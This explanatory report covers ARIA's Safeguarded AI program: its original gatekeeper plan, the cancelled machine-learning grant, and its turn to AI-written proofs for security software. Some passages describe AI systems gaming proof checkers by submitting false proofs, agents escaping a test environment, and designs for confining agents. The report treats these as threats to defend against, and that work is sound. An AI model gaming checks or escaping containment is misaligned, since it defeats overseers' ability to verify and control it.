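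The temperature limit makes a good specification because drug makers already set it for their own purposes. HASH's other rules for this system are harder to use. One requires the system to always detect a breach correctly, but no proof about software can guarantee that a thermometer works. Another forbids moving medicine from a higher-priority destination to a lower one, which assumes that somebody has ranked the destinations. Ink & Switch, a software research lab, describes a surge in vaccine demand during a pandemic, when a factory is short of workers and cold transport is scarce. Planners must then decide which regions get medicine without an agreed way to rank the patients in them, and a sensible local choice can cause shortages several steps down the chain.

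HASH also found in its interviews that most planners did not want full automation soon, but did want to approve or change what an AI proposed. They kept much of their reasoning in their heads and in spreadsheets. When an AI system could not explain a recommendation, they often repeated the analysis by hand, which added work. HASH therefore expects customers to move through six steps, beginning with combining their data and documenting their decisions. In the last two steps, an AI would recommend actions for people to approve, and then carry out some itself.

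Getting data was the most persistent obstacle. Some factory machines kept their records only locally, suppliers would not always share theirs, and company rules restricted what outsiders could see. HASH offered pilot partners its software for free and used artificial data for prototypes, but acknowledged that only real data could show whether a system met a customer's needs. HACMS had moved its methods from a quadcopter to a helicopter, whereas HASH had built prototypes but did not yet have a customer's system to move its methods to.

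The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the HACMS air team had $18 million and worked on machines whose designs its members already had. HASH spent a year on work that the HACMS team could largely skip because Boeing was a member, such as learning what customers do and would accept. HASH planned pilots with multinational companies for 2026. By then ARIA had decided to concentrate on cybersecurity and canceled the second round of funding for physical domains, though it let existing projects finish and considered extending a few (ARIA's reasons are on Ammann's program page).

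### What ARIA looks for now

In her May 2026 call, Ammann looks for software that meets three conditions. First, proving it correct must reduce risk far beyond the component itself. Good targets sit at a point that attackers have to pass, protect many other systems, and have a credible path to adoption. Second, the team must be able to write a meaningful security specification, produce machine-checkable proofs, and make clear what remains unproved. Third, the targets must become more ambitious as AI gets better at proof, ideally in steps she calls a "tractability ladder".

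For critical infrastructure, she favors components that can be added without redesigning the whole system, because operators run old software that they cannot easily shut down. Boeing's staged rebuild met the same need. Her other priorities are widely shared software such as browsers and operating systems, the computers that run AI models, and proof checkers themselves.

ARIA's 2024 call allowed it to pay customers to take part, but it no longer does so. It offers builders introductions to infrastructure operators and judges proposals partly on their plans for adoption. If a team takes no steps toward using or selling its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code. This gives builders a reason to look for users, but a HACMS-style partner would have known during the design work which features it needed.

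### Four domains compared

HACMS, HASH's project and the 2026 call suggest five criteria for choosing a domain. The specification should already exist or be easy to agree on. The owner of a real system should want the result enough to lend engineers and data. Tests should show mistakes within weeks. An adversary should be able to attack the claim, since builders rarely think of every way their assumptions can fail. For a program motivated by AI safety, success should also reduce the chance of harm from advanced AI, or at least show how to do so.

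The answers below are judgments, and some depend on which part of a domain a team picks.

| Question | Vehicle security | Grid control | Verified software for AI data centers | General-purpose AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed specification? | Yes, for memory, messages and isolation | Partly: limits on frequency and equipment, but not on how much safety is worth its cost | Mostly: who may read, change or send what | No, except for narrow rules |
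| Does an owner want the result? | Yes: Boeing and the US Army took part | Probably, but operators cannot risk experiments on a live grid | Probably: AI companies have secrets and customers to protect | Yes, if the assistant stays as useful |
| Is feedback quick? | Yes, from test flights and red teams | In simulation, yes; for rare blackouts, no | Yes, from red teams | For obviously bad answers, yes; for delayed harm, no |
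| Can an adversary test it? | Yes | Partly: attackers can test the software, but not the forecasts of weather and demand | Yes, including the AI system itself | Yes, but there is no proved claim to refute |
| Is it relevant to harm from advanced AI? | Slightly | Somewhat: it would test a world model | Considerably, for theft and escape; hardly at all for harmful advice | Very |

Vehicle security does best on the first four questions and worst on the last, while the AI assistant does the opposite. This is partly because people can use a general-purpose assistant for almost anything, which makes it both dangerous and hard to specify. Choosing an easier assistant does not solve the problem, because few people worry about one that is simple to verify, such as an assistant that only answers questions about train times.

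Data centers offer a compromise because engineers can specify what an AI system may reach without specifying what it should say. One of Ammann's sample projects would run each AI agent in its own compartment. The agent would hold unforgeable tokens, like the capabilities in seL4, for the files, tools and network addresses it may use. If it started a second agent, that agent could receive only authority that the first one passed on. The builders would assume that an attacker may already control the agent, and prove that it still cannot use anything for which it holds no token.

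This would address some of what went wrong when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in 2026, if the tokens matched what people meant to allow. The proof would not cover harmful combinations of permitted actions. If an agent holds one token for reading a company's payroll and another for sending email to anyone, it can email everyone's salary details to outsiders without breaking a rule.

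### Do easy demonstrations help?

Easy demonstrations can produce parts that harder projects need. Fisher and colleagues argue that the software most worth verifying is software, such as kernels and compilers, that people can use to build other trustworthy systems. HACMS was able to build on seL4, and a project to contain a powerful AI will similarly need an isolated computer to run the AI on and a proof checker the AI cannot fool.

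The proof checker may be the clearest example. Developers who reward AI systems for finding proofs also unintentionally reward them for finding bugs that make a checker accept false proofs. Ammann's threat model for a verified checker includes an AI system that submits such proofs. Researchers have verified the Candle checker down to its machine code, but doing the same for a richer system such as Lean, at an acceptable speed, remains an open problem. Success would matter for every later guarantee that relied on AI-written proofs, including guarantees about physical systems.

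Demonstrations also create users and trained engineers. ARIA cites the HACMS helicopter, nine years after its final flight, as evidence that verified systems can withstand attack. A persuasive design on paper would probably not have had that effect.

One argument against demonstrating vehicles first is that HACMS succeeded with properties its engineers could enforce through the arrangement of a system's parts. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the approach becomes less useful if that arrangement changes while the system runs, or if safety depends on too many large components behaving correctly. An AI assistant that writes and runs its own programs can have both problems, so securing ten more vehicles would add little evidence that anyone can prove an assistant safe.

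The public may also misread a successful verification. If an AI company announces that its assistant runs on formally verified software, customers may conclude that the assistant's advice is safe. The announcement could be true, but a verified kernel would not prevent the assistant from recommending a fatal dose of a drug.

Most importantly, an easy domain can leave the difficult part of the plan, modeling the world, untested. In 2024 ARIA noted that the world model for verified software is implicit in the logic of the specification, so engineers do not have to build a separate one. That makes the work more likely to succeed, but it doesn't show whether people can model a hospital, a grid or a population well enough for a guarantee to be meaningful. That question will stay open if every funder chooses data centers.

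The two cases are compatible, because the first is about building useful parts and the second is about drawing conclusions from them. A program could put most of its money into confinement and proof checking, and some into one modest physical domain with a real owner. Cold transport would suit this better than a national grid, since a distributor could test the system on one route and let staff approve each decision. The program could follow the HACMS model, with an open simulator for all the researchers and a restricted route where the distributor's engineers apply the result.

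Feedback would also come sooner. If the team proved that no more than one shipment in 1,000 would exceed its temperature limit, 3,000 shipments without a breach would support that figure with about 95% confidence. A large distributor might send that many within months. But this assumes that breaches are independent, and a heat wave can cause many breaches on the same day, so the team would need results from several seasons.

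## What happened when ARIA ran a safety program on the DARPA model?

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 to show that powerful AI could run systems such as electricity grids under mathematical guarantees. By autumn 2026, its new demonstrations were about AI-written proofs for security software. ARIA changed course quickly, before committing the money for the parts it dropped. But HACMS had already shown that proof can protect conventional software, and the new projects will provide little evidence about whether anyone can guarantee how a learned system behaves in the world.

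### The plan of 2024

David Dalrymple, the software engineer who designed the program, co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and then spent years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. In early 2024 he published his thesis, the document in which an ARIA program director makes the case for a program. According to Ammann, who later succeeded him, the program had two aims. The first was to show frontier AI doing valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in settings where mistakes are expensive or dangerous. The second was to use these successes to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. ARIA gave the program £59 million and about three and a half years, until the end of 2027.

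In June 2025, when Ammann was still the program's technical specialist, ARIA described the goal as a secure production facility. The most capable AI would stay contained inside it and produce narrower AI systems, each with a guarantee for one setting. Only those narrower systems would leave. For example, a contained AI might design a controller for a city's home batteries, and the grid operator would receive the controller and its proof without dealing with the AI that made them.

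The work had three strands. The tools strand would supply languages for describing the world and stating safety rules, software for checking proofs, and interfaces for the people involved. The machine-learning strand would adapt frontier AI to use those tools. The applications strand would try the result on real problems.

Nine teams received first-phase applications funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, SAGEflex, suited Dalrymple's thesis because it involved a useful learned component that people would not deploy without a guarantee. Britain's future grid will have to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, which is too complex for traditional central control. Multi-agent reinforcement learning could help by training many devices to make local decisions that also work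 well together, but grid operators have not adopted it because it comes without safety guarantees.

For the machine-learning strand, ARIA planned a single grant of £18 million, about 30% of the program's budget. It wanted the money to go to a nonprofit, which the winners could set up for the purpose. ARIA (2025) first offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to write full proposals over three and a half months.

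The conditions were demanding. Universities and for-profit companies could not host the work, although they could help found a separate nonprofit to host it. Applicants needed at least £3.6 million in conditional pledges from other funders and a plan to prevent leaks of their AI models. They could use up to 40 of a proposal's 50 pages to describe the organization, including its legal form, the powers of its board, and how it would keep profit from changing its mission.

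### How ARIA canceled the £18 million grant

Applications closed on 1 October 2025. As the deadline approached, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls the technology officer's reply: "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realized that he could, and he quickly agreed. By his account, the three then called the chief executive, who approved. ARIA published the decision on 28 November.

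Dalrymple's reason was that AI companies were building most of what he had planned to pay for. Every frontier model over the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the nonprofit METR showed the same trend. He now expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the skills the workflow needed, so a dedicated research team was worth much less.

ARIA's June call had already required applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools performed on each of their goals. Applicants then had to predict how much the results would improve over two years, both from their own work and from general progress in AI. If most of the improvement would come from general progress, £18 million of funding would add little.

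Later results support Dalrymple's judgment about proof. The two researchers who verified the xv6 kernel in 102 days used commercial AI agents. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues then reported a larger result in *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026). Their team, all from Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, verified key security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages.

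A person guided one AI agent in writing the specifications. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which cover the library's machine code without any changes to make it easier to verify. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust, roughly as many as for xv6.

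The evidence is weaker for the other skills the gatekeeper workflow required, such as modeling a physical system or training a controller that a verifier can handle. Neither xv6 nor Signal required a model of anything outside a computer. Dalrymple claimed only that "many" of the capabilities would arrive without ARIA's help.

His explanation also covered only technical skills. ARIA had wanted the new nonprofit to set a standard for how an organization with powerful AI should govern and secure itself, which better commercial models do not do. The tools strand includes social scientists who study how people could govern the program's technology, but they are not running a laboratory that has to protect valuable models and answer to an independent board.

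The decision was also an easy test of DARPA-style management, because ARIA had not yet chosen a winner. Applicants lost the time they had spent on their proposals, but no team had to stop its research partway through. When Safeguarded AI canceled later work on applications, it let the projects already under way finish.

### New leaders and a new aim

Early in 2026, ARIA canceled the second phase of the applications strand. It had planned to choose two to four application areas in July 2026 and have the teams deliver products or real pilots by the end of 2027.

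Ammann's program page explains the cancellation by comparing two ways of selling AI. A company can offer a general-purpose chat service, or it can provide access only to AI systems that come with a guarantee for a particular job. The applications teams were supposed to demonstrate the second, which would greatly reduce the risk. This plan assumed that companies might choose not to make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved that assumption wrong.

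The reasoning makes sense because a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI system behind it. If attackers can get an equally capable system elsewhere, a proof about the grid's own controller does not stop them from breaking into the grid's computers. Secure software helps no matter which AI system attackers use, but it protects only against attacks on software. It would not stop someone from using AI to design a biological virus.

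The program's turn toward HACMS began before Kathleen Fisher, who had designed HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. In the November interview, Dalrymple cited HACMS as evidence that verified software can be secure. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet instead of through dedicated wires. Fisher was already the incoming chief executive at the time of the interview, so her appointment may still have influenced the discussion.

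Dalrymple then became the program's technical advisor, and Ammann replaced him as director. Ammann had helped run Safeguarded AI since before it began. ARIA said the tools teams would keep their contracts, funding and objectives.

In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis that changed the program's aim from agreement on gatekeepers to societal resilience, which means making the systems people depend on harder to break. She cited the speed of AI progress and the lower chance of a timely international consensus on gatekeepers.

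| Strand | Plan in mid-2025 | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A toolkit for guarantees about the control of physical systems | A broader toolkit that also covers software, hardware and scientific models, with the £18 million from machine learning |
| Machine learning | One £18 million grant to a nonprofit | Canceled |
| Applications | Two to four physical domains, with products or pilots by the end of 2027 | A £20 million call for verified security software |

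Ammann compares the most ambitious version of the toolkit to the relational database, an idea Edgar Codd published in 1970 that much of the world's record-keeping now relies on. The program's theorists want a single mathematical language that can describe a computer program, an electrical circuit or an epidemic. Engineers would then build a database for these descriptions that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof.

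For example, the database might contain a proof that a shipment of medicine at 6.5 °C can reach a cold store three hours away without passing 8 °C, because it warms by at most 0.3 °C an hour. Suppose an AI agent then learns that the cooling unit is weaker and raises that limit to 0.6 °C. The shipment could now reach

6.5 + 3 × 0.6 = 8.3 °C,

so the old proof no longer applies. In Ammann's design, the database would identify the rule that the change breaks, and it would recheck only what the change affects. Thousands of agents could therefore work on copies of the same model and combine their results without relying on one another's accuracy.

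But a database cannot show whether 0.6 °C is the right figure. Ammann expects that people will still have to trust mainly specifications and assumptions like this one, so part of the tools strand is developing ways for people to inspect them. Proofs can be checked without trusting the AI agents that write them, but the agents' usefulness still depends on how reliable and well-behaved they are. Her thesis leaves open whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

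### The security call and its first projects

The £20 million call opened on 20 May 2026. Ammann argues for it in a SoTA Letters essay. AI models now find flaws that experts missed for decades, and she supports using the same models to find and fix flaws first. But these models help attackers about as much as defenders, and attackers can use a flaw until defenders install the fix. A patch also fixes only one flaw, while a proof can rule out a whole class of them.

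Ammann compares the task to the work before the year 2000, when programmers repaired software that stored years as two digits and the feared breakdowns mostly did not happen. The comparison works well as a call to act early but less well as a guide to the difficulty, because those programmers knew exactly which mistake they were looking for. She notes that nobody knows the date this time, and that writing the right specification for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

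In the call, Ammann estimates that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. She starts from an estimate that cyberattacks cost several trillion pounds a year and counts only the share caused by attacks on code. The figure is therefore the value of stopping nearly all such attacks everywhere. A handful of verified components could prevent only a small part of these losses, and only where people install them.

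By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects under the call. Ammann's program page gives two examples of their goals: containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. Containing agents resembles the call's sample project for running each AI agent in its own compartment. It is also the closest of the known targets to the program's original purpose, because the proof would limit what an AI system can do.

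Eight teams is more than the three to six building teams the call described. At the advertised minimum of £2.5 million each, eight building teams would use the whole £20 million and leave nothing for the red team. ARIA must have given some teams less, found more money, or counted the red team as one of the eight.

The first sprint was due to end in the last week of October. Even a full set of red-team reports from it would be a small sample. Better evidence will come from whether later attacks on the same software also fail and whether anyone installs it.

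ARIA is also looking for more builders. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants, a second round opened on 4 September, with a deadline of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November. Every project has to end by November 2027, so a team starting in January 2027 would have less than 11 months. ARIA may also fund no one in a given round.

### Was the redirection a success?

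ARIA showed that a funder on the DARPA model can respond to a change in the field within months. The 2024 plan assumed that the program would have to develop much of the AI capability it needed. When that assumption failed, Dalrymple could cancel the plans for about 30% of the budget, and ARIA could move the money to tools that would become more useful as models improved. A funder that had to keep its original plan would probably have spent 2026 and 2027 paying a new nonprofit to compete with companies that had far more money.

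The redirected program also produces results faster. Dalrymple pointed out that results come much sooner in information technology than in physical industries, and said he expected AI to change society earlier than he once had. A red team can attack a firewall within weeks, but it would take years to learn whether a controller for millions of heat pumps meets its promised failure rate.

However, ARIA has moved into verified software, the field it left out of its 2024 applications call because it thought AI researchers already accepted the approach there. Leaving it out made sense when the goal was to change minds about what guarantees can cover. The 2026 program is meant to protect computer systems, so an accepted method is an advantage. Still, success in 2027 would do little to persuade a skeptic that anyone can guarantee the behavior of a learned controller or a medical assistant.

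Critics of guaranteed-safe AI had raised their main objections before the change. Hatfield-Dodds had argued that the domains where the approach is feasible are not the important ones. That objection mostly doesn't apply to Ammann's new case, because secure software matters if attackers have powerful AI, whether or not anyone can verify that AI. The security projects also don't need the detailed models of the physical world that Dickson considered impractical. But the canceled applications were ARIA's main chance to test whether either critic was right about the original proposal, and that question remains open.

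The program still supports some work on learned behavior. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 projects on the theory behind the tools, of which at least 11 were still active in September 2026. One active project, led by Alessandro Abate at Oxford, works on formally certifying AI agents. Others study certificates for systems that behave partly at random, and a logic for verifying machine-learning systems. The May thesis also keeps neural controllers within the toolkit's scope and leaves open another call for applications in 2027. However, teams funded through that call would have only months before the program ends, which is enough time to build a prototype but probably not a controller that an operator trusts.

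The security projects do address a question that HACMS left open, which is whether proof can become cheap enough for ordinary industrial software. Ammann concedes in SoTA Letters that formal methods "have never quite made the jump" from useful in principle to useful at scale. If eight teams each verified important software in a few months, that would be good evidence that AI has changed this.

But Google's result makes it harder to say what ARIA adds. By the agency's definition, a program must pursue something unlikely to happen without it. Dalrymple stopped the machine-learning grant because companies would do much of that work anyway, and the Signal proofs suggest that companies may now also verify widely used software. ARIA's money would make more difference for software that no large company has reason to verify, such as the code in a device that protects a small water company's network.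 By the same test, the Android project needs a stronger justification, since Android is Google's product.

The machine-learning organization was also supposed to maintain the toolkit, and nobody has clearly taken over that job. Under the June 2025 schedule, the teams building the toolkit would finish in August or September 2027 and then hand it to that organization. Ammann's May 2026 thesis lists the toolkit's maintenance and governance among the questions still to settle. The program closes a few months after the toolkit is due.
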